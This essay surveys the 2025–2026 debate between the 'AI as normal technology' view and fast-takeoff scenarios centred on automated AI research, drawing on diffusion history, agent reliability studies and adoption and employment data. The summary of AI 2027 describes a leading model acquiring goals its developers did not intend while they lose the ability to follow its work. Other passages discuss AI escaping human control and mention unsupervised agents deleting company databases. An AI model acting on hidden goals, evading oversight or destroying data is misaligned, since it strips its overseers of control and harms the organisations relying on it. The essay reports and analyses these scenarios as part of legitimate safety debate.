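# The "AI as normal technology" case against centring AI safety on automated AI research

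## The 2025 dispute and the argument in outline

On the normal technology view, artificial intelligence is a general-purpose technology comparable to electricity, which will transform economies and institutions over decades and which people can keep under control throughout. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, named the view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They offered it as an alternative to the fast-takeoff view, which is common among people who work on AI safety, the field concerned with preventing severe harm from advanced AI. On the fast-takeoff view, the event to prepare for is the automation of AI research itself, which could take AI from roughly human level to far beyond it within months or a few years. The two sides disagree about forecasts, and therefore also about where to direct limited researchers, money and political attention.

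### The loop inside the laboratory

Automated AI research means AI systems designing, building and testing better AI systems. Part of that work is engineering, which includes writing the code for an experiment, running it and fixing what breaks. Another part is what researchers call research taste, the ability to choose what to study next and which experiments should get computing time. An AI that writes excellent code may still have poor research taste, so coding could be automated long before research as a whole is.

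If AI systems did all the work of AI research, they could build a better successor, which could build a better one still. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 458* (2026) that people might soon build a system smart enough to develop its own successor. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) reported in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that Clark has put the chance of this happening by 2028 at 60%.

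The term "recursive self-improvement" is loose, and a company that announced it could mean very different things. Narayanan (2026) pointed out in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the term could describe a language model that proposes small changes to its own design, tests them automatically and keeps whatever works, which is close to what tuning software has done for years. It could also describe an AI that replaces the creativity of the worldwide research community, which numbers hundreds of thousands of people.

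An intelligence explosion is a period in which the loop makes AI progress accelerate sharply. The loop may not cause one, because the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than the AI's ability to find them. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI moves from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

By 2025 this pathway had become the main concern of many safety planners. Even its critics Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, described the superintelligence worldview as the one that dominated the discussion. The concern is easy to understand. Laws and safety research take years, and a takeoff lasting months would leave little time to start on either once it was under way. It would also begin out of public view, in a company's internal deployment (the use of its own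 models, including unreleased ones, in its own work). And if each generation of AI helps to train and supervise the next, a flaw in one system's goals could pass to its successors while the human staff lose the ability to check.

On these assumptions, most other questions about AI look secondary. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that the systems the loop produces would make any current list of things AI cannot do irrelevant. The planners also had evidence of the companies' intentions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that perhaps nothing about advanced AI mattered as much as its use to speed up AI research. Both camps later agreed in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) that OpenAI and Anthropic were explicitly planning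 to automate their own research as fast as possible.

### Two essays in one month

The best-known version of the pathway is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025. It describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that trains its models mainly to speed up AI research. In early 2026, AI assistants make OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster. In March 2027 the company develops a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. Co-author Eli Lifland explained on a Lawfare podcast that this coder triggers the later advances. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, but algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold because AI research involves more than coding. The company then trains its systems in research taste and in working as large teams. By August it has an AI that surpasses every human at all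 the cognitive tasks of AI research, and superintelligence follows in December, nine months after the coder. By then OpenBrain's staff can barely follow the work, and the leading model has acquired goals that differ from the ones they tried to give it. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the company slows down.

In a later note on *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought that the events in 2027 might plausibly unfold up to about five times slower or faster.

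On 15 April the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The date came from a symposium at the Institute, and the essay was not a rebuttal to *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor later explained in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that the two were published so close together by coincidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" in three senses. The first is a description of current AI as a tool that people direct and that spreads through products and organisations, as earlier technologies did. The second is a prediction that this will stay true for the foreseeable future, which they present as their median expectation without attaching probabilities. The third is a prescription that people can and should remain in control of AI, and that doing so requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. The prescription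 matters separately from the prediction because they don't believe technology determines its own course. They think political choices could still bring about very different futures, including the one described in *AI 2027*.

The word "normal" has caused confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor have since said that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world, but that nobody would have noticed what it was arguing against. They compare AI to electricity, the internet and the Industrial Revolution, so "normal" does not mean mundane. They also expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, so it does not mean weak. When some readers warmed to the essay after the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, they warned that those readers might have misunderstood it. They predict that the effects of AI will be slow, so neither a poor model release nor a breakthrough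 is evidence for or against their view.

A normal technology can still be harmful. "AI as Normal Technology" lists risks such as mass job losses in particular occupations, growing inequality, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding, and argues that these matter far more than catastrophic risks if AI is a normal technology. Thompson, summarising the case, added that new technologies normally inflate financial bubbles, create monopolies and go through years of unsafe use before regulation catches up.

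The essay explicitly sets two limits on its scope. It leaves out military AI, which its authors think needs a separate analysis. It also does not look beyond a world in which AI is much more advanced than today's, because someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for industry but not for computers.

### The argument in five premises

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their essay as the statement of a worldview, so any numbered version of its argument is a reconstruction. The argument below is reconstructed as a challenge to safety planning built around automated AI research.

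1. AI changes society only as fast as society takes it up, and that is slow. There are four stages: invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products that use them), adoption (the decision by a person or firm to use a product) and diffusion (the wider spread, with the changes to firms, habits and laws that it demands). Each stage has a speed limit, something that caps how fast it can go. Diffusion is the slowest, and in the case of electric power in factories it took about forty years.

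2. The automation of AI research will be gradual and partial. AI developers already rely heavily on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that reliance to keep growing, and think a single moment at which someone "achieves" recursive self-improvement less likely. Narayanan's later reason for expecting gaps is that AI does best at tasks whose results a machine can verify. Speed and efficiency are of that kind, while creativity is not.

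3. Faster research meets further limits. Some of these lie within AI research, such as the cost of computing and the tendency of researchers to crowd around popular ideas (the field sidelined neural networks for decades). Others lie outside it. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires trials on people and organisations, and societies will not let AI developers multiply those at will. An AI that improves its own design does not thereby remove a limit of this second, external sort.

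4. Greater capability does not by itself bring power. Capability is what a system can do on a task. Power is the ability to change the world, which also depends on access, resources and permission. Narayanan and Kapoor picture loss of control as a chain: growing capability gives AI systems power, and powerful systems then escape human control. People on the fast-takeoff side doubt that anyone can break the first link, so they concentrate on alignment, the attempt to make a system's aims match those of the people responsible for it. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the effort into the first link.

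5. Harm arises mainly where people deploy AI, so the defences belong there. Their example is the phishing email. A model that receives a request for a persuasive message cannot tell whether the sender is a marketer or a thief, but email filters, browser protections and staff training can stop the theft whoever wrote the message. They would use the same downstream defences against an AI that acts against its user's intentions.

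Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that effort should go to the points where AI enters use and to building resilience, a society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm, before harm occurs. They argue that neither intelligence explosion scenarios nor nonproliferation should set the agenda. Nonproliferation policy limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, and they expect it to concentrate power and make societies more fragile.

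Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the first premise is enough for their claim that AI's impact will be slow, which they call "applicable even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". If an AI company produced a decade of new methods overnight, someone would still have to turn them into products, and hospitals, courts and factories would still have to reorganise around them. Premises 2 and 3 are then extra support. This explains why their long essay spends little more than a paragraph on recursive self-improvement, which puzzled the other side.

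However, premise 1 can support that conclusion only together with premise 5, which holds that benefits and risks both come mainly from deployment. Without premise 5, AI's slow spread through the economy would not show that danger is slow to arrive. Kapoor and Narayanan have since separated the economic and safety arguments. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they use slow diffusion to support their forecast about jobs, but they base their case on misuse on the balance between attackers and defenders, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. They had already noted in the 2025 guide that a reader could coherently accept their economic argument and reject the one about safety. In a footnote to the guide, they also concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely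 to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

### The exchange, 2025 to 2026

- 3 April 2025: Kokotajlo and colleagues publish *AI 2027*.
- 15 April 2025: Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appears at the Knight Institute.
- Mid-2025: the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replies. Its central disagreement with the essay is over recursive self-improvement, which it expects to begin within two to ten years and to cause a profound jump in capabilities. It disputes six of the essay's theses, beginning with slow diffusion, and one of its supporting points is that nothing much stops AI companies from quickly adopting their own latest models.
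- 9 September 2025: Narayanan and Kapoor publish their guide. They decline to answer the reply point by point, because they think its authors have misidentified what the disagreement turns on. They add that external bottlenecks would keep recursive self-improvement from leading to superintelligence, and that the field is nowhere near it anyway.
- 12 November 2025: members of both teams publish a joint article in Asterisk on what they agree about, after the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought them together.
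- 6 May 2026: Thompson praises the 2025 essay, finds that the economic evidence so far fits it, and asks what happens if it is wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan answer later that month, mainly on his suggestion that the dangers of AI justify extraordinary government action.
- 9 July 2026: Narayanan gives a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. He defends the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and names recursive self-improvement as a possible one. He now regards recursive self-improvement as achievable in the laboratory, but AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the edited transcript, also contains his prediction that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

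## Why AI's effects are expected to take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast of slow change on how earlier general-purpose technologies spread and on obstacles they already see for AI. In slides on the essay, they use software development as an example to explain the four stages and their speed limits.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | Speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
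| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials with working professionals | The last stretch of product development; the gap between capability and reliability |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | The time people need to learn; safety |
| Diffusion | Software tailored to each user or team | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The stages also affect one another. Slow adoption slows innovation, because developers discover many of a product's faults only when people use it. In July 2026, Narayanan thought the last stage had not really started, even in software engineering, where workers adopted AI early.

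### From a capable model to a dependable product

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam. "AI as Normal Technology" treats this as weak evidence of its ability to do legal work. The exam mostly rewards recall of the law, which is what language models are best at. Preparing a court filing takes judgment and has no single correct answer, so it is hard to turn into a benchmark. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, in general, the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles the work that defines a profession. They put more trust in trials that give professionals an AI product and measure the difference it makes, which generally find a modest benefit.

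Development slows further when mistakes cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which a better car can drive on harder roads and so collect better data. That loop has taken more than two decades because developers could not responsibly put millions of unsafe cars on the road to learn. The AI Futures Project answers that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It attributes the twenty years to the amount of data today's systems need, which could shrink. This is a good objection to the example, but it explains only part of the delay. Even a car that learned quickly would have to drive a very long way before anyone could be confident that it rarely kills people.

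Another obstacle is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people in an organisation share but have never written down. A model can't learn it from text. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers will have to acquire it sector by sector, and sometimes firm by firm, while privacy rules limit how much firms can pool.

Narayanan and Kapoor have worked hardest on measuring the gap between capability and reliability. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, has an accuracy of 70%. It might complete the same 70% of tasks every time, in which case a company can hand it those tasks. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing each time it attempts any task, which makes it of little use unsupervised. Ordinary benchmarks would give it the same score in both cases.

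Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set out to separate the two. (Narayanan is also a co-author.) They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, with an agent that can change bookings and issue refunds. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, made the agents' tools fail at random, and changed details such as date formats. From this they computed twelve metrics in four groups:

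- Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. If it succeeds in a share p of its runs, the task scores (2p − 1)², which is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. In the example above, the first agent scores 1 and the second 0.16.
- Robustness is how much of its accuracy the agent keeps when a tool breaks, a data format changes or a user phrases the request differently.
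- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Narayanan's keynote called this dimension calibration, although calibration is strictly one part of it. An agent that is 80% confident should be right 80% of the time.
- Safety, which the keynote called operational safety, covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm follows when it does.

Accuracy rose steeply over those two years, but overall reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points, according to Narayanan's keynote in AI as Normal Technology. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Consistency stayed low, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to attempt a task. Minor rewording still made many models perform worse, though most handled broken tools well.

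However, Rabanser and colleagues' overall score does not reflect that recent models broke rules far less often than older ones. The score averages only consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers sensibly report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster. The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each.

The team acknowledges a further objection, that enough capability would make reliability redundant as a separate concern. The consistency formula partly supports this. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task scores 0.96, so consistency can't stay low if accuracy on the relevant tasks approaches 100%. The gap is therefore a lasting barrier only where accuracy stops improving before that point. Narayanan himself hopes that reliability will keep improving.

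For now the gap mainly limits unattended work. Coding assistants spread widely despite their inconsistency because a programmer checks the result before it takes effect. Narayanan's rule of thumb is that an agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running without supervision.

### Safety and the sepsis tool

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted most slowly where the stakes are high. In earlier research, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them. One example is predicting the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems still used decades-old statistical techniques. They attribute this largely to safety, because the failures of more complex models are harder to anticipate.

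The main example in "AI as Normal Technology" is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection that is often fatal. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released the tool in 2018. Researchers at the University of Michigan later checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The tool missed 67% of the sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*.

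The model had performed much better in Epic's own tests, for at least two reasons. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, as doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so it was partly predicting a diagnosis that someone had already made. Epic had also identified sepsis cases from billing codes, a definition that one of the Michigan researchers called imprecise in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health policy institute.

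The story shows how badly a laboratory result can mislead, but it is weaker evidence that hospitals are slow to adopt risky AI. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the original tool as a form of logistic regression, one of the simple, old techniques that Narayanan and Kapoor contrast with complex AI. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it quickly and learned about the problems afterwards. Health systems commonly install such tools without first testing them on their own patients.

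Fixing the sepsis model was the slow part. Epic released a second version in 2022. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using that version and more than 100 were still using the first. Wong and colleagues tested the second version on about 227,000 hospital encounters and found it better than the first at all four health systems. But when it was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

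Regulation can slow the adoption of AI where caution does not. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. Regulators sometimes act only after an accident. For example, they added curbs on trading after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such rules to keep adoption slow in high-stakes uses, and they want governments to write rules where none exist. Their forecast therefore depends partly on governments following their recommendations.

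### How many people use AI, and for how much of their work

Outside high-stakes settings, adoption has been quick by at least one measure. According to a national survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers had reached only 20% after three years.

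Narayanan and Kapoor replied that a person who asks a chatbot one question a month counts as a user. In the same survey, AI accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. If AI saves a quarter of those hours, labour productivity rises by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. They also pointed out that computers were expensive for households, whereas anyone could open a chatbot for free. They thought AI may have spread more slowly than the PC when measured by hours of use.

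The same survey now covers two more years. In August 2026, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, 60.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI and 40.5% of workers used it in their jobs. AI was involved in 5.3% of work hours and saved time equal to 2.1% of work hours.

The economists' current series gives higher figures for 2024 than the essay does, so the 5.3% is not comparable with the essay's 0.5% to 3.5%. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts AI's share of work hours at 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 and the time saved at 1.6%. Both exceed the essay's ranges, so Narayanan and Kapoor's example understated the early effect. The share of hours then rose to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. The August reading was lower, but a single survey wave is too little to show a real decline.

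Workers reported saving about 39 minutes for every 100 minutes of AI-assisted work in 2024, and about 40 in August 2026, even though AI models improved enormously between those dates. Almost all of the additional time saved came from people using AI for more of their work, and hardly any from saving more time per hour of use. The figures are workers' own estimates, and newer users may be pulling the average down. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if habits and workplaces, rather than the models, were the main constraint.

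Other surveys give very different results depending on the question. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby group, found that 75% of American adults had used generative AI and 30% used it daily (Wham, 2026, *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI*). *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) describes research in which only 28% of employees said they used AI at least weekly. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 81% of US firms were not yet using AI. These numbers are compatible, since plenty of people use AI at home, or at work without their employer having adopted it.

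Even heavy use has changed only parts of the job so far. In a Gallup poll described by Kemp (2026) in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, frequent users said they spend less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026), who studies how people adopt technologies, finds all of this ordinary to the point of being boring. Early adopters show what a tool can do, and most people wait until its usefulness is obvious.

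### Forty years of factory electrification

The estimate of decades is based mainly on history, especially the history of electricity. Electric motors did little to raise productivity in American industry for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. When electricity arrived, owners commonly replaced the engine but kept the layout. An intermediate arrangement, called group drive, used one motor to turn a shaft for a group of machines. The large gains came with unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafting, so firms could build them on one storey and arrange the machines in the order that materials moved through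 the plant. Firms could also alter one department without stopping all the others. Narayanan and Kapoor add that factories had to change how they hired, trained and supervised people, and that managers could learn how to do this only by experiment.

David and Wright's account also suggests that electricity is a less exact precedent for AI. Electrification was delayed partly because existing factories still worked and were not worth scrapping, and partly because the price of power fell substantially only after about 1914, as large regional utilities replaced small local plants. After mass immigration from Europe ended, industrial wages rose to 50–70% above their level of a decade earlier, relative to prices, which helped push firms to reorganise work. AI needs expensive data centres, but a law firm can use a chatbot without replacing its office building. AI could therefore spread faster than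 electricity did if much of electricity's delay came from waiting for buildings to wear out and power to get cheaper, but it has no such advantage if the delay came from reorganising people.

Productivity in American manufacturing (output relative to the capital and labour used) grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major groups of industries. This precedent supports expecting a long wait for the effects of a new technology, but it doesn't show that the effects will be gradual when they come.

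### Decide, execute and deliver

Software engineering is the best available test of the stage model, because AI is strongest there and regulation does little to slow its adoption. AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026) divides the work into three layers. The "decide" layer is working out what to build, which requires understanding customers, priorities and sometimes legal requirements. The "execute" layer is designing the program and writing the code. The "deliver" layer is testing, integrating and maintaining the software, and being accountable for it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has compressed the "execute" layer and left the other two largely intact.

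Writing code is only part of a software developer's job. A 2019 review found that the share of time developers spent on it ranged from 9% to 61% across earlier studies, and Narayanan puts the execute layer at perhaps a third of the work. At that share, an AI that did all of it instantly would make a team only one and a half times as productive. The best evidence for the model comes from research on 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. With AI agents, they wrote eight times as many lines of code but published only 30% more releases.

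The outer layers could shrink too. AI can already make some of the smaller decisions, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to make more. But they argue that once any company can delegate a decision to AI, getting it right no longer gives anyone an advantage, so people move on to harder decisions. For the deliver layer, they argue that even if AI became good enough to release important software unchecked, societies could use law and professional norms to keep a person accountable.

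A company in a hurry can choose to forgo accountability, though. Narayanan and Kapoor regard cases of unsupervised agents deleting company databases as lapses that make the news because they are rare. They also admit that nobody has good data on how often people leave AI unsupervised in high-stakes work, which is what would settle the question.

### The boldest adopters

The AI Futures Project thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor should have looked at how individual workers adopt AI, rather than how institutions do. A hospital's medical director who wanted to install a sepsis predictor had to hold meetings, sign an expensive contract, bring in IT specialists and send doctors for training. A doctor who wants ChatGPT to check a treatment plan only has to type it in. One member of the group, a doctor near San Francisco, reports that he and a growing number of his colleagues regularly do this. The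 group's reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in one year, and a survey in which 62% of programmers already used AI to write code. Workers did much of this without their institution's approval, and sometimes against its rules.

The group argues that general models fit easily into work because people can consult them much as they would an assistant, so the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. For example, after an update in July 2025, the social network X's chatbot, Grok, began calling itself "MechaHitler". X took it down only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The group also rejects hours of use as a measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get a tariff policy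 from a chatbot in one sitting. The group prefers to look at the amount people will pay for AI, which has been growing at a historically fast rate.

The survey economists later measured AI use by occupation and task in Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), which surveyed nearly 14,000 workers between August 2025 and May 2026. The results partly support each side. Around 80% or more of computer programmers, financial advisers and chief executives use AI at work, as do 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers, about twice the share that standard predictions gave. Workers who have freedom over how they do their jobs often find uses that nobody planned, much as the AI Futures Project described.

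The same data also show institutions limiting people's use of AI. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries use AI, compared with a predicted 61%, and doctors use it less than predicted for prescribing treatments. The economists point to privacy rules and the consequences of errors. They call adoption "widespread but shallow": more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by more than half of the workers who perform them. The 76% figure for doctors may also reflect shallow use, since a doctor who has consulted ChatGPT about a clinical decision may still make most decisions without it.

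The AI Futures Project has the stronger argument about early adoption, because professionals started using AI without waiting for their institutions. But the claim about decades is mostly about diffusion, the reorganisation that follows adoption, and individual use does not show that this has begun. The group does not explain why bold users would force everyone else to reorganise quickly. The obvious possibility is competition. Fortune has reported that some firms using AI have cut product cycles from two or three years to as little as six months. If their rivals have to match them or go out of business, forty years is far too long an estimate. So far such firms are a small minority, and the economists find that people learn slowly, with workers using AI for more of their tasks once they have at least six months' experience with it.

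### Layoffs and hiring

Several technology companies have blamed AI for large job cuts. In early 2026 the payments company Block laid off 4,000 people, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, credited AI. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap, which cut about 1,000 jobs in April, had been facing an activist investor who wanted lower costs. AI as Normal Technology reports the same pattern in every such software case that Narayanan and Kapoor examined.

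Employers have also attributed few layoffs to AI in official filings. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers to tick a box on their mass-layoff notices if AI was a cause. By late May 2026, one company had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Employers may prefer not to tick the box, so the true number could be higher. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large staff cuts because of what they expected AI to do, and only 2% because of AI they were already using.

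Layoffs are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. Firms that need fewer people tend to slow hiring instead, because dismissing staff is expensive and loses their knowledge. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that the number of software engineers in the United States was still growing, but by about 3 percentage points a year less than they would have expected without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as reassuring, partly because the method misses people who became self-employed. But over three years, the slower growth would leave software employment roughly 9% lower than it would have been without AI. Slower hiring also most affects people looking for a first job, who are not counted in layoffs.

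Both the normal technology view and the fast-takeoff view predict modest effects of this size at this stage. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not expect AI to transform the wider economy before it has automated AI research. Healthy employment figures and low shares of working hours are therefore not evidence against them, nor is rapid adoption by individuals evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. A collapse in employment while people still did most AI research would have surprised both sides. The AI Futures Project bases most of its case on adoption by AI companies, governments and the military, and accepts that factories will take longer. The few thousand people who build frontier models are too few to affect a national average, however much of their work they hand to AI.

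## Whether AI companies escape the limits on adoption

In all of Narayanan and Kapoor's historical cases, a technology had to spread through thousands of organisations before it had much effect. Proponents of a fast takeoff reply that automated AI research is different, because only the few companies that build frontier models have to adopt it. This is the main objection to premise 1. It also leads to premise 2, because quick adoption would achieve little if AI can't do the research.

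### The argument for an exception

The AI Futures Project puts AI companies first among the adopters it considers decisive, because their adoption drives the loop in which AI improves AI. They face no heavy regulation, they badly want the result, and their staff are better at using AI than almost anyone. They can also use a new model before the public has heard of it. Each improvement therefore helps with the next almost immediately, and the loop can repeat many times while the rest of the economy is still getting used to older models. Slow diffusion matters again only at the end, when the group thinks superintelligent systems could help remove the obstacles, for example by influencing the bureaucracies that cause delay.

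Most of the speed limits in the four-stage model do look weaker inside an AI company. The same people invent the method, build the tool, decide to use it and rearrange their own work around it. The know-how that an AI would have to pick up already belongs to the company. Mistakes are cheaper too. A self-driving car that fails on the road can kill someone, whereas a failed experiment on a small model wastes some computing time. Narayanan's own rule of thumb allows an agent to be both general-purpose and unsupervised if the stakes are low, and a good deal of AI research meets that condition. (The final training run of a flagship model does not.)

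The two sides disagree less about whether automation will be gradual than it seems, because neither expects a sudden jump. They disagree about how steep the curve will get. The AI Futures Project forecasts smooth curves that become very steep, and compares them to the face of Mount Everest, which is smooth but unsafe to ski down.

There is now good evidence that AI companies adopt AI quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code. The increase took about fifteen months, compared with forty years for factory electrification.

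Anthropic has also started to reorganise, the stage that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slowest. Once its engineers could produce code faster than their colleagues could read it, human review began to hold up the work. An automated reviewer now checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. In a test on old code, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Other bottlenecks remain, since staff working with AI now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

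The objection is therefore right about adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed that AI companies were slow to use AI, and they accept in premise 2 that these companies already rely on it heavily. Their case against the loop depends on what AI can do once a company has adopted it.

### Verifiable and unverifiable work

In the July 2026 keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan takes the companies' plans seriously. But "recursive self-improvement" can mean anything from automated tuning to replacing the worldwide research community, so a company could truthfully announce that it had achieved it by automating tuning while still far from replacing that community. Narayanan also argues that recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence are four separate kinds of progress, and that none implies any of the others.

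Narayanan expects near-term self-improvement to be lopsided, because AI is much better at verifiable tasks, where a machine can check whether the result is right. A machine can measure whether a program runs faster, for example, so a model can practise speeding up code with automatic scoring, but there is no agreed test of whether a research idea is creative. Narayanan suggests two further reasons why creativity might lag. People seem to build their concepts from a small stock of reusable parts, which makes distant connections easier to find. They also improve their picture of a problem while they work on it, which is why sleeping on it can help. Narayanan thinks today's AI systems cannot do that, but presents all this in the keynote as hypotheses that need testing.

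Anthropic replies that AI research seldom depends on flashes of insight. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Anthropic says Claude now does very well. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* illustrates this with an imaginary laboratory of 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for small gains within the current approach and 200 explore new ones. Both groups spend much of their time writing and running software. The essay concedes that models often fail completely at producing interesting hypotheses, but asks whether they need to produce them if a brilliant researcher can have many automated junior researchers test each idea.

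If AI did four fifths of the work instantly and the remaining fifth still took people as long as before, research would go five times faster. So AI research could speed up enormously even if Narayanan is right about creativity. But the figures of 800 and 200 are invented for illustration, and the hours people spend on a kind of work don't show how much progress depends on it.

AI researchers disagree about this too. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI masters programming, then becomes more autonomous and eventually makes discoveries. Their predictions diverged after that point, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. Company researchers see more of the unreleased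 technology, but they also have more incentive to believe in it. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the sample may overrepresent those with strong opinions.

### New ideas on verifiable problems

In July, Narayanan conceded that AI creativity might have had a few successes, especially in narrow areas such as the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A verifiable task may also be a creative one, because verifiability concerns the result and creativity concerns how someone reaches it. A mathematical proof, for example, can be easy to check and still need a new idea. If AI can reliably tell which of its ideas worked, it may come up with good new ones.

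However, AI research is harder to check than a mathematical proof. A computer can check a fully written-out proof with certainty and at modest cost. A company may have to pay for a large training run to find out whether an idea improves a frontier model, because a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one.

In one experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety that required new ideas but had a clear score. The problem was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap the agents closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing, and they designed every experiment themselves.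 But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

A narrower version of Narayanan's distinction therefore still holds. AI should do well on research questions that someone has already posed and that a quick experiment can answer. It may do worse at choosing questions and at judging ideas whose value becomes clear only after months of work or an expensive training run.

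### Trials with software developers

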